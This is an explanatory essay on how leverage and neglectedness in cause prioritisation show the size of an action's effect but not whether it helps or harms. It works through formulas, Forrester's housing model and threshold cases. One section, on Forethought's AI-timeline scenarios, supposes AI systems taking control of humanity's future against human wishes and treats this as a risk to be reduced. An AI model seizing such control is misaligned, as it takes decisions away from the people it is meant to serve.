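# Leverage, neglectedness and whether an action does good or harm

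## What leverage and neglectedness measure

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems, such as malaria, factory farming or the risk of nuclear war, to find where extra money or work would do the most good. Foundations do it before they make grants, and some people do it before they choose a career. Much of the thinking behind it comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. Two features of a problem matter a lot in these comparisons. Its importance is how much good would come of solving a given share of it. Its neglectedness is how few resources already go to it. The fewer there are, the larger the proportional increase from one more dollar or worker.

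An intervention point is any place where someone could act to change outcomes. It may be a whole problem or something much smaller, such as an empty seat on a government committee, a research question that nobody has taken up, or one team in a company. People who think in terms of leverage and neglectedness often conclude that they should act at an intervention point because it matters enormously and few people work on it. Both reasons describe the intervention point but leave out what the action would do.

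### The three-factor formula

A more exact framework underlies the informal reasoning. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) credits it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it at the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky judged problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Tractability is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, later defined the factors so that they can be multiplied together. Most people learn this version from *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, which calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) still relies on the framework to argue that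 improving the future deserves priority comparable to making sure that humanity has one.

What a donor or a worker wants to know is the good done per extra unit of resources, where a unit might be a dollar or a year of someone's labour. That is hard to estimate in one go, so the framework breaks it into parts:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
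- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the other units cancel. "Percentage of the problem solved" is in the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, and "percentage increase in resources" is in the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness.

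Suppose a disease causes the loss of 1,000,000 years of healthy life every year, so that solving 1 percent of the problem would gain 10,000 healthy years. Governments and charities together spend $10 million a year on it. Suppose also that doubling this spending would eliminate 10 percent of the disease, and that smaller increases work in proportion, so 1 percent more money eliminates 0.1 percent. (If returns diminish, the first 1 percent would do somewhat more, but assuming proportional returns keeps the arithmetic simple.) If a donor gives $100,000, spending rises by 1 percent, 0.1 percent of the problem goes away, and the world gains 1,000 healthy years at $100 each.

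If spending already stood at $1 billion and everything else were unchanged, the same $100,000 would increase it by only 0.01 percent. That would solve 0.001 percent of the problem and gain 10 healthy years, at $10,000 each. The disease would be just as bad, and doubling the spending would still solve the same share of the problem. The donor would do one hundredth as much good only because a hundred times more money was already there.

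Real problems behave roughly like this if returns diminish, and 80,000 Hours argues that they usually do, because people take the best opportunities first. Mass immunisation of children, for instance, is an extremely effective way to improve health, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so the next donor can add less. Spending can differ more than a thousandfold between problems. About $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to tackling factory farming. To keep such numbers manageable, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors. It calls the resulting estimates of impact extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores to compare problems.

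The informal argument "it matters enormously and few people work on it" covers two of the formula's factors but leaves out tractability. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and only a tiny number of research institutes try to prevent its physical causes. But one reason so few try is that many scientists believe the problem is very hard. If they are right, extra money might achieve little, even though the problem is large and neglected.

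### Expected value

Nobody knows beforehand what a grant or a year of work will achieve, so the "good done" in the formula is an expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem therefore scores the same as the certainty of solving a tenth of it. 80,000 Hours admits that someone who dislikes risk may not value the two equally, but treats the equivalence as a good approximation. MacAskill and colleagues go further and assume that maximising expected value is the fundamental rule for choosing under uncertainty.

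Expected value counts bad outcomes as negative. A project with a 60 percent chance of saving 100 lives and a 40 percent chance of causing 200 deaths has an expected value of 60 minus 80, or a loss of 20 lives, even though it is more likely to save people than to kill them.

### Three uses of "leverage"

In its general sense, leverage is how much outcomes change for a given amount of effort at an intervention point. The word also has narrower senses, and switching between senses within an argument can introduce errors that no one notices.

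In systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole act on each other, a leverage point is a place where a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything. Donella Meadows, a systems analyst, gave this definition in a magazine article, *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), now available from Nonprofit Quarterly. She tells of a subdivision of identical houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall, where the residents could see it turn. The households with the meter in the hall used 30 percent less electricity. Her other examples include a 1986 rule that made American factories publicly report their emissions of hazardous air pollutants. The rule set no limits or fines, and by 1990 emissions had fallen by 40 percent. Meadows ranked nine kinds of leverage point, from the weakest, numbers such as taxes and standards,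 to the strongest, the mindset that gives rise to a system's goals and rules.

Her sense of the word has nothing to do with how many people are already at work. She guessed that about 95 percent of attention goes to the numbers at the bottom of her list, so the strong places might well be neglected, but that is a claim about where people look and forms no part of the definition. A place can be a leverage point with a crowd around it. (Her teacher Jay Forrester used to say that the crowd was often pushing the wrong way.)

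MacAskill and colleagues use "leverage" for a ratio between the return on the next bit of work and the average return. Let *X* stand for progress on a problem and *W* for the work done so far. Let *X*₀ be a full solution and *W*₀ the total work that a full solution would take. Then

leverage = (d*X*/d*W*) ÷ (*X*₀/*W*₀)

The first bracket is the progress that a little more work would bring now. The second is the average progress per unit of work over the whole job. When a problem takes 1,000 person-years to solve, the average person-year solves 0.1 percent of it. If the next person-year would solve 0.5 percent because easy parts remain, leverage is 5. If the easy parts are done and the next person-year would solve only 0.02 percent, leverage is 0.2.

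This ratio is not always higher for more neglected problems. If every person-year achieves the same amount, leverage is 1 whether ten people work on the problem or ten thousand. If returns increase, as they might for a telescope that is useless until someone fits the last mirror, leverage rises as work accumulates. High leverage therefore does not imply that few people are working on the problem, and MacAskill and colleagues add that a small amount of existing work is a reason to do more only if returns diminish.

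MacAskill has used two names for this factor. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, he calls it "neglectedness", but concedes that it would perhaps be more accurate to say that it measures how neglectedness affects the cost-effectiveness of further work. The book's accompanying technical report calls it "leverage" to avoid confusion.

Writers on AI strategy use "leverage" in another sense. Much of their planning depends on how soon AI systems will be able to do all AI research and development. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which this happens by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" there means a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario comes true, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

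AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. The value of an effort to prevent it is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. In a note it describes as rough, Forethought estimates that this future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. On the higher figure, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than one and a half points in the 2027 scenario to have higher leverage there. The value of preparing for a scenario also depends on its probability. If the 2027 scenario had twice the leverage and a quarter of the probability, preparing for it would be worth half as much.

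One common argument for concentrating on the earliest scenario is that it is more neglected. Forethought accepts this point but weighs it against others, including that later scenarios leave more time to build up money, staff and understanding. It also finds that the best scenario to focus on depends on what a person can offer. Researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have the most leverage over takeover risk if AI comes soon, and funders if it comes somewhat later, since large sums take time to spend well. So leverage in this sense depends on the strategy and the person pursuing it as much as on the scenario.

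### Size and sign

An effect's size is how much changes. Its sign is positive if the net expected effect is good and negative if it is bad. Saving 1,000 lives and causing 1,000 deaths are effects of the same size with opposite signs.

Meadows's definition of leverage covers only the size of the changes that a small shift produces, and those changes may be terrible. In the numerical versions, which count "good done" or "progress", it is mostly an assumption that the effect is good. Forethought supposes, for simplicity, that every strategy it compares either lowers the risk of takeover or improves the future if no takeover happens. The 80,000 Hours solvability scale gives a problem 0 points if doubling the effort would solve 0.01 percent of it and 8 points if doubling would solve all of it. The scale is logarithmic and cannot represent negative values, so a field in which extra effort made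 matters worse could not get a score.

In principle, the calculation could show whether an action does good or harm. MacAskill and colleagues define importance by how progress on a problem changes the total value of the world, including all later consequences, and that change can be negative. But someone has to estimate those consequences, and measuring neglectedness doesn't help, because it only involves counting the staff and money in a field.

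### Areas and actions

The formula scores problems, but people take particular jobs or pay for particular campaigns. The score also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. 80,000 Hours points out that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Narrowing the description can also lower the score, and an action is narrower than any problem. When 80,000 Hours estimates solvability, it looks for the best interventions it can find. A reader can therefore learn something from a high score about what good work in the area might achieve, but rather little about the particular work they have in mind.

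Germany's environmental movement took both kinds of action on energy policy, for the same broad reasons. According to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, it increased support for solar power, which MacAskill counts as a success. The German Greens also campaigned to phase out nuclear power entirely. Coal largely replaced the lost nuclear power, which did great damage to the climate, and on some estimates the extra air pollution killed a further 1,100 people every year. Someone who wanted to support the movement could have established that climate change was important and that German campaigners were short of money, but would still have had to find out what each campaign was likely to do.

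## Why a high score does not show that an action helps

The three-factor score estimates the good done per extra dollar on the assumption that the money goes towards solving the problem. Some well-meant campaigns, studies and products make the problem worse, so a high score does not prove that the extra dollar will do good.

### Where the formula assumes progress

Take a problem that would be worth 1,000 units of good to solve completely. Let *R* be current spending on it, and let *e* be its tractability, in percent solved per 1 percent of extra spending. Then

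good done per extra dollar = 1,000 × *e* ÷ *R*

Suppose *e* is +0.1. If the world already spends $100 million a year on the problem, an extra $10,000 gains 0.01 units. If it spends only $1 million, the same $10,000 gains 1 unit. This is the usual argument for working on neglected problems, and the arithmetic is right.

Now suppose *e* is −0.1, so that 1 percent more spending makes the problem 0.1 percent worse. The extra $10,000 loses 0.01 units in the crowded field and 1 unit in the neglected one. The harm is a hundred times greater in the neglected field because $10,000 is a larger share of the spending there. The good was greater there for the same reason.

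The algebra allows a negative *e*, but someone has to include the likely harms when estimating tractability, because neither importance nor neglectedness measures whether the next project helps or does harm.

People assessing tractability seldom check for harm. 80,000 Hours judges interventions by their potential upside and its likelihood, but has no matching criterion for the downside. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for people who study how AI might cause a permanent catastrophe, defines importance as the amount of risk reduced "assuming substantial progress". This definition is sensible for ranking research problems, but it allows a researcher to rate a problem as highly important without asking whether a given project would produce any progress.

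Neglectedness has a related weakness, because it counts people by what they are trying to do, whether or not they succeed. Sasha Cooper (2017), in *Against Neglectedness*, points out that some climate campaigners promote nuclear power and others oppose it. Even if the two sides cancelled each other out, their combined budgets would make climate change count as less neglected. A volunteer choosing between them would also find that both sides have the same importance and neglectedness, although they want opposite things.

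### Leverage and the chance of harm

To keep the size of an effect apart from its sign, write an action's expected value as

expected value = *L* × [*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*]

*L* is leverage, *p* is the probability that the action helps, *B* is the benefit if it helps, and *H* is the harm if it does not, with *B* and *H* both measured before leverage multiplies them. Because *L* is positive, multiplying by it never turns a loss into a gain, so whether the action is worth taking depends only on the expression in square brackets.

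The bracket is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*). So the chance of helping that an action needs depends on how bad failure would be compared with how good success would be:

| Harm compared with benefit | Chance of helping needed to break even |
|---|---|
| a quarter as large | 20% |
| equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 75% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |

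Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of helping and otherwise does harm. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the bracket comes to 0.6*B* − 0.4*B*, or +0.2*B*. If the harm would be three times as large, it comes to 0.6*B* − 1.2*B*, or −0.6*B*. In the second case, moving the project from a place with a leverage of 1 to a place with a leverage of 100 turns an expected loss of 0.6*B* into one of 60*B*. The person who moves it may well feel that the project has become more worthwhile, since so much more now depends on it.

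Many projects neither help nor harm. To allow for them, let *q* be the probability of harm, so that the bracket becomes *pB* − *qH* and the remaining probability is that of no effect. A project with a 5 percent chance of helping and a 2 percent chance of harming is then worth doing only if the harm would be less than two and a half times the benefit. Such low figures are plausible. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) cites research by the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American group, which found that up to 75 percent of evaluated social programmes had no measurable positive effect and that some did measurable harm.

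The philosophers Côté and Steuwer also give a case where the sign of an action's effect depends on how far ahead one looks. Relief agencies can reach hungry people in a war zone only with the consent of local warlords. The food saves many lives, but the economist Angus Deaton and others have argued that such aid helps oppressive regimes stay in power, prolongs the violence and in the end leads to more deaths. An evaluator who counts one year of results and another who counts twenty could agree on the aid's leverage but disagree on whether it does good or harm.

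They suggest that donors might reasonably care more about ruling out harmful projects than about finding every good one, much as criminal courts let many guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In the formula, a donor with this attitude treats *H* as several times larger than *B*, and so will want a much better than even chance that a project does good before acting.

Leverage still helps to rank actions whose bracketed terms are positive, but it also makes mistakes about *p* more serious. With equal benefit and harm, a 55 percent chance of helping gives an expected gain of 0.1*BL*, and a 45 percent chance gives an expected loss of the same size. Few people can tell a 55 percent chance from a 45 percent chance when they judge a novel project.

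The formula simplifies by giving benefit and harm the same multiplier. If the worst possible outcomes are much more extreme than the best ones, *H* grows faster than *B* and the break-even probability rises. Also, *p* is not always independent of neglect, since other people may have stayed away for reasons that bear on *p*. Anyone using the formula has to estimate both effects and include them in the terms inside the bracket.

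### Leverage and the timing of advanced AI

Forethought's note on AI timelines, with its scenarios for 2027, 2035 and 2045, shows how much work can go into estimating leverage. In its model, *S* is the probability that humanity avoids an AI takeover and *F* is the value of the future if it does. The model assumes that a future under AI takeover is worth nothing, so the expected value of the future is *S* × *F*.

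Someone can raise this product in two ways. Reducing the risk of takeover adds *F* times the increase in *S*, which Forethought calls takeover impact. Improving the future that follows if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing an AI-enabled coup, adds *S* times the increase in *F*, which Forethought calls trajectory impact. In both cases, the value of the work depends on a quantity the worker does not control.

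An appendix therefore estimates *F* for each scenario. Its two authors, identified there as Mia and Will, assume that nearly all the expected value lies in the chance of a near-best future. They calculate that chance by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before:

- no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost all the world's resources
- humanity avoids other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and wars between great powers
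- enough power goes to people whose values are good enough to lead somewhere good after reflection
- society does not then go wrong in its reflection or in reconciling different values

| Scenario | Mia's estimate of *F* | Will's estimate of *F* |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The 2035 scenario's 30 to 50 percent advantage over the 2027 one comes from these figures. Its advantage over the 2045 scenario is about 55 to 90 percent. The 2027 scenario does worse mainly because so few people might seize so much power, and the 2045 scenario does worse mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence. The percentages compare the value of the future in each scenario and do not measure leverage. For trajectory work, the note tentatively favours the 2045 scenario because humanity is more likely to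 avoid takeover when AI comes later, though it leaves open whether *F* would be easier or harder to raise.

The authors call several of their inputs "illegible guesses". They initially thought later scenarios would probably have better futures, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. Their absolute estimates differ by a factor of three to five. There also seems to be an arithmetic error. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 (75, 95, 55 and 40 percent) multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower the top figure from roughly 90 percent to about 75 percent. The authors' main point, that the value of the future matters as well as the reduction in risk, is conceptual and does not depend on these numbers.

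Forethought assumes that every strategy does good in one of the two ways, so its comparison cannot show which strategies do harm. But the same model also applies to harmful strategies. If a well-meant project raised takeover risk by one percentage point, it would destroy 30 to 50 percent more value in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. A project could also improve one factor while worsening the other. If it raised *S* from 80 to 81 percent but lowered *F* from 0.27 to 0.26, perhaps by leaving fewer people in control of AI, the product would fall from 0.216 to about 0.211. The project would then do harm overall, but it would look like a success in a study that measured only takeover risk.

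### Thresholds and S-curves

Neglect is an unreliable guide even to the size of an effect. Inferring impact from neglect works only if returns diminish, so that a graph of results against resources is concave, meaning it flattens as it rises. *Concave and Convex Altruism* observes that simple rules such as favouring neglected causes start to fail when the curve is convex, meaning it steepens as it rises.

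Côté and Steuwer describe a farmer who wants to clear lumps of hardened magma from her field. Each lump takes two people to lift, so if she hires one worker, nothing gets moved. If she concludes that the next worker will also achieve nothing, she won't hire a second, and the lumps will stay. Côté and Steuwer call this myopic marginalism. They argue that charity evaluators make the same mistake when they use the return on the last dollar to predict the return on the next.

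Social customs can have thresholds too. In communities that practise female genital mutilation, men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, and women have few prospects outside marriage. A family that gives up the practice alone therefore puts its daughter at a disadvantage, even though everyone would be better off if all families stopped. Once enough families stop, the pressure disappears and the others quickly follow. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation after a large enough minority abandoned it.

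Here, whether an effort does good or harm depends on its scale. Suppose 100 families follow a custom that collapses once 30 of them have given it up. Each family that stops early loses 1 unit of welfare, and the end of the custom is worth 1,000 units to the whole community. A campaign that persuades 20 families and then runs out of money leaves those families 20 units worse off in total. If it persuades ten more, the custom ends and the community gains the full 1,000 units. In Côté and Steuwer's general version, each additional recruit before the decisive one lowers welfare, unless someone compensates the people who go first.

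A campaign that nobody else supports starts as far from the threshold as possible, so a small donor may do least good, or even harm, where neglect is greatest. A donor who can pay for all 30 families faces a different choice. Economists can divide the credit in threshold cases using the Shapley value, which averages each participant's contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. It gives half the credit to each of the two people lifting a lump. But calculating it requires knowing how many people the job takes, which the farmer knows and a campaigner against an old custom usually does not. Past cases may be little help. For example, China was the only country that practised footbinding, so nobody could have learned the threshold from an earlier success elsewhere.

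Cooper makes a similar point about problems such as developing a vaccine, where work produces almost no benefit until the last piece is in place. If the breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so every hour contributes equally whether it comes early or late, and diminishing returns have little relevance.

Other problems may follow an S-curve, with slow progress at first, fast progress in the middle and slow progress again near the end. Donny Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the spread of solar power as an example and argues that most real problems follow this pattern, partly because people get better at the work as they do more of it. For example, a problem might be 27 percent solved after $40 million, half solved after $50 million and 73 percent solved after $60 million. Under the standard logistic formula,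 the next $1 million solves about 2.5 percent of the problem at the halfway point. The first $1 million solves less than 0.1 percent, about the same as $1 million spent after the first $100 million, when the problem is nearly solved. A donor who always chose the most neglected problem would therefore get about one fortieth of the return available at the halfway point.

A speaker quoted in *A cause can be too neglected* thinks AI risk was once at the bottom of such a curve. If people had suddenly decided that AI mattered, with no earlier thinking to draw on, they would not have known what to do and would first have had to find out where anyone could contribute. Set-up costs have the same effect, because they can use up a small sum but leave part of a large one for further work. The same discussion includes a proposal to measure neglectedness for an investment of a stated size instead of for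 one extra person or dollar. The same field could then be a poor choice for someone with $10,000 but a good one for a foundation with $10 million.

80,000 Hours disagrees about how common increasing returns are, and thinks they are more likely within a single organisation than across a whole problem area. It doubts they are typical even of very small fields, because the first people to enter one learn whether the problem is easier than everyone assumed, and that knowledge is valuable in itself. For example, an early worker on AI risk who produced no results but discovered which questions were worth asking did not waste their time. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks S-curves refute the framework, but it concerns the average field, and a donor has to choose a particular one. If a campaign has a known threshold, or a laboratory needs $5 million before it can open, those facts are stronger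 evidence than the general tendency.

The formula breaks down when nothing is being spent on a problem. The first dollar is then an infinite percentage increase, and Cooper notes that the problem's tractability is undefined. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already gets at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The difficulty returns when someone can define a problem however they like. Suppose one poor person receives no aid. "Helping this person" is then a completely neglected problem and looks far more promising than "reducing poverty", although a dollar would do this person exactly as much good as it would do a neighbour whom a charity already helps.

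### Estimating the effect directly

A donor wants to know the true effect of the next dollar, and *Evaluation Frameworks* describes the three factors as a proxy for it. Some critics therefore ask why anyone should use the proxy when a direct estimate is possible. Tractability multiplied by neglectedness is the share of the problem solved per extra dollar. Anyone who knows that share and the value of a full solution can calculate the good done per dollar without counting who else is working on the problem. How much a dollar achieves depends on neglectedness, but also on political opposition, the incentives to solve the problem and how much coordination it takes. A direct estimate also works no matter how returns change as spending grows.

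The economist Lant Pritchett used this approach to compare research on economic growth with direct help for poor households. One well-studied programme of direct help produced about $1,720 of benefit per $1,000 spent. Pritchett put the cost of employing every economist in the world from 1960 to 2010 at $300 billion, and the gain from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. At the direct programme's rate, $300 billion would have bought about $516 billion of benefits, which is a little under 4 percent of $14 trillion. So if half a century of economics made China's change just 4 percentage points more likely, it did more good than the same money would have done as direct help. Nowhere in the calculation did Pritchett need to show that growth research was neglected. (His figure is an average over the whole profession, however, and a donor deciding whether to fund one more economist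 would need a separate estimate.)

Breaking the estimate into parts is still useful. Almost nobody could guess how much good an extra $1,000 for AI safety research would do, but people might manage rough estimates of how good it would be to solve the problem, what doubling the number of researchers would achieve and how much money the field already has. An absurd figure is also easier to spot for one of these parts than for the total. The three factors are therefore most useful when people know least about what particular work would do, which is also when they know least about whether it would do good or harm.

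Direct estimates can get the sign wrong too if they leave out costs. 80,000 Hours mentions that some people do not consider economic growth good at all, because of side effects such as climate change and the faster invention of dangerous technologies. A donor who agreed would have to subtract those costs from Pritchett's $14 trillion, and the result might be negative. Direct estimates still have an advantage, because each one covers a particular piece of work. Its author has to state what that work would cause, so critics can see what is missing.

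### Comparing problems and judging actions

Neglectedness is often the easiest of the three factors to estimate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that researchers give it too much weight. They see people dismiss a problem merely because others are interested in it. Problems should be judged by the product of all three factors, not by whether neglectedness passes some threshold. A crowded problem that rates 10 for importance, 10 for tractability and 1 for neglectedness has a product of 100, while a neglected problem that rates 2, 2 and 10 has a product of 40. Cooper had met the same habit in conversations about climate change, which several people had dismissed as not very neglected. *Is Neglectedness a Strong Predictor of Marginal Impact?* (2018) finds that neglectedness is a weaker indicator of impact the more closely other funders share one's values.

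Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn that the framework is unsuitable for grantmakers, influential thinkers or entire research communities, though it can guide an individual researcher whose choice leaves the rest of the field unchanged. If a whole community abandoned problems because they were not neglected, those problems would soon become far more neglected. 80,000 Hours suggests that groups work out the ideal distribution of people across problems and then move the actual distribution towards it.

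Defenders of the framework can say that most of this criticism is about a use that nobody designed it for. 80,000 Hours offers it as a way to compare problem areas and treats the choice of a job as a separate question, which also depends on considerations such as how influential the role is. Even for comparing areas, it puts limited trust in the scores. It is reasonably confident that one area is the better choice when the gap is 4 points, a hundredfold difference on its logarithmic scale, and it regards a gap of 3 or less as a close call. The scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, which 80,000 Hours does not believe. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks wrote with three other researchers, scores several AI research problems on the three factors but adds that these "do not define a strategy".

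On this defence, people should first use the framework to find a promising area and then assess each action there on its own evidence. Gil, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the second step can overturn the result of the first. Importance mostly belongs to a whole cause, since everything done about nuclear war shares the same stakes, but tractability and neglectedness vary between interventions. Cooper looked through a list of 76 British animal charities and found only four that appeared to focus on factory farming, so few charities may work on a particular problem even in a field that looks crowded. Gil treats an area's score as a starting assumption that good evidence about a particular intervention should override.

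The defence is sound, and it includes the admission that a high score is no evidence that every action in an area is beneficial. How much evidence the score provides depends on the action. Someone who plans to carry out one of the interventions on which a high tractability score was based has some reason to expect similar results in similar conditions. Someone with a new plan can rely on the score for the size of the problem and the number of people already working on it, but has to estimate the plan's chance of doing harm separately.

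## Why the same place can allow great benefit and great harm

Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used computers to simulate how companies, cities and economies change over time. He liked to tell how he would analyse a company, find a leverage point and go to explain it, then discover that people there already knew where it was and that "everyone is pushing it in the wrong direction". Donella Meadows retells the story in the article that Nonprofit Quarterly republished.

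If Forrester was right, people can judge leverage well and still be wrong about whether their action does good or harm. But his story is weak evidence of how often this happens. Companies tend to call in an analyst when something is going badly, so he probably met few managers who were pushing in the right direction.

Meadows's main example is economic growth. In Forrester's world model, growth in population and output was a leverage point for poverty, hunger and environmental destruction. Governments agree with Meadows that growth matters enormously, but they try to speed it up, while she thought they should slow it down. Lant Pritchett's estimate of how much growth benefited China gives some support to the governments' view.

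William Patterson, a management consultant, gives a simpler case in Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*. A visitor unfamiliar with central heating finds a building too hot on a cold day and opens a window next to the thermostat. The draught chills the thermostat, the heating comes on, and the rest of the building gets hotter. The visitor has found the most sensitive spot in the building, and warming it instead of cooling it would have turned the heating off.

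### Forrester's model of subsidised housing

Forrester's best-known case of pushing a leverage point the wrong way comes from *Urban Dynamics* (1969), his book about a computer model of an imaginary American city. *An Answer From the Computer* (Frazier, 1971), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, explains how the model works. The model tracks three ages of business (new, mature and declining), three groups of people (managers, skilled and semi-skilled workers, and the "underemployed") and a type of housing for each group. The underemployed are mostly unskilled people with no job, a part-time job or a marginal one.

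The city has a fixed amount of land. Its businesses, housing and population grow exponentially for about 100 years, until the land runs out. After that, nobody can build without tearing something down, and most buildings are still too new for that to pay, so they age. A new business becomes a mature one after about 12 years and a declining one after another 20, and it offers fewer jobs at each stage. Managers' housing passes to skilled workers after about 30 years and to the underemployed after another 50. The model also assumes that low-income housing holds twice as many people as middle-income housing of the same size, as Jarzynka (2006) notes in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*. As the city ages, it therefore has more room for poor people but fewer jobs for them.

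Migration connects the parts of the model. People keep moving in until the city is no more attractive to them than anywhere else. According to Bartelet's *Slum dynamics*, the city's attractiveness to the underemployed depends on five things: the chance of moving up into skilled work, vacant housing, public spending per head, available jobs, and whether the authorities are building low-cost homes.

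Forrester took the city after it had stagnated and added a housing programme:

1. An outside government pays for new homes, enough each year for 5 percent of the underemployed. The city pays nothing, and the construction work provides some jobs.
2. The homes attract more underemployed people from elsewhere.
3. They also take up land that new businesses could have used.
4. The newcomers need more public spending per head, so local taxes rise and discourage businesses further.
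5. Skilled workers leave, jobs become scarcer, and demand for low-cost housing goes up again.

Shortages of land and labour hold the programme to about half its planned size, but after 50 simulated years the city is still worse off than before. Forrester then simulated the opposite policy, demolishing 5 percent of the housing for the underemployed each year and giving the land to new industry, and more of the underemployed moved up into skilled work. In a later version of her article, Meadows therefore calls subsidised housing a leverage point and concludes that a city and its poorer residents are better off with less of it.

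Three other programmes also had disappointing results. One was a job training programme that turned 5 percent of the underemployed into skilled workers each year, without fail and at no cost to the city. New arrivals and tougher competition for skilled jobs cancelled out almost all the gain. Another gave the city extra money from central government. After 50 years, the city had 8 percent more underemployed people, and the number of them per available job was 9 percent higher. Since even free training that always worked achieved so little, the migration rule must explain most of the result.

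### Doubts about the model

John Kain, a Harvard professor whom Frazier quotes, thought that Forrester exaggerated how strongly housing attracts migrants. If poor people move mainly for work or to join relatives, the programme draws in far fewer of them and much of the predicted damage disappears. In Forrester's model, vacant homes and the building programme each add to the city's appeal, so housing attracts people in two ways.

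Forrester offered little evidence for these relationships. *A Systemic Shift*, a historical study of his diagrams, finds that *Urban Dynamics* never supports its assumptions with published research. Patterson objects that every variable in the model is part of a feedback loop. A model built that way will resist almost any policy, so the resistance Forrester found may be a result of his equations and not evidence about real cities.

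The American housing department gave Forrester's team $210,000 to validate the model, with an advisory committee that included some of his harshest critics. The team tried the model out in Lowell, a declining mill town in Massachusetts. Louis Alfeld, who directed the work, describes the result in Alfeld (1995), *Urban dynamics*. The committee rejected nearly all of the model's relationships because they had no published data behind them. The team could match Lowell's population to the census but had no hard data on its past housing and employment. So many other things affected the town's decisions that nobody could isolate the model's influence. Alfeld says that those who worked there know it helped, but he offers no comparison that would persuade anyone else.

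Jarzynka admits she is biased against the model, because her grandmother lived in public housing for 22 years and could have afforded nothing else. She faults Forrester for ignoring racism and questions his assumptions about land and mobility, but finds that his predictions often match evaluations of real housing policies. Meadows's own evidence is that American cities later tore down many of their big housing projects. However, a city might demolish a project because of bad design or poor upkeep, so the demolitions do not show that fewer subsidised homes would have been better.

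Critics also disagreed with Forrester about what counts as success. Frazier reports complaints that Forrester never set out his criteria for judging a programme and that he left out the suburbs. People who move to a city for a subsidised home presumably expect to live better there. The model includes the crowding and taxes they bring, but not what happens to them if the homes are never built. Demolition can therefore make the city look healthier partly by keeping poor people out of it.

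Alfeld later helped apply the theory in Concord, a pleasant small town near Boston whose residents wanted to stop it growing. The town bought land along its scenic roads and limited utility expansion. Between 1970 and 1990 its population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500, while the price of a three-bedroom house rose from $42,500 to over $300,000. Alfeld thought this increase was acceptable in exchange for stopping growth, "particularly when only the newcomers paid it". A family that could no longer afford to move to Concord might reasonably say the policy had done harm.

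So the housing model is best read as an account of how a generous programme could make things worse. It cannot show whether American housing programmes did so.

### Two heavy tails

Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, make a case that does not depend on any one model. They start from what they call the Heavy Tail Hypothesis, a common belief among effective altruists that the best causes, interventions and charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, and so account for a large part of all the good that charity does. On a graph of how much good interventions do, these rare successes form a long tail to the right. They argue that the usual reasons for believing in this tail are also reasons to expect one on the left, made up of rare interventions that do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary failures.

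One reason to expect a right tail of extremely good outcomes is that there are famous examples, such as the eradication of smallpox, a disease that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. But China's Great Leap Forward, which its leaders meant to industrialise the country and increase its harvests, caused a famine that killed tens of millions. If a few striking successes are good evidence of a right tail, then failures like this one are good evidence of a left tail of extremely bad outcomes.

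Effective altruists also point to systematic studies, especially in global health, in which the best interventions are a hundred or even a thousand times as cost-effective as the worst. These studies provide less evidence about the left tail, where interventions do great harm, because researchers usually study interventions they expect to help. A ranking of treatments by years of healthy life gained per dollar will therefore include few that reduce healthy life, but this is no evidence that harmful interventions are rare.

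Another argument is that charities lack the market pressures that businesses face, because the people who pay for charity are rarely the people it serves. Competitors soon crowd into any unusually profitable business opportunity, so few remain, but extraordinary charitable opportunities can lie unused for years. There is also little to force a harmful charity to close. It can keep its donors happy while it hurts its beneficiaries, whereas a company whose product hurts its customers loses sales.

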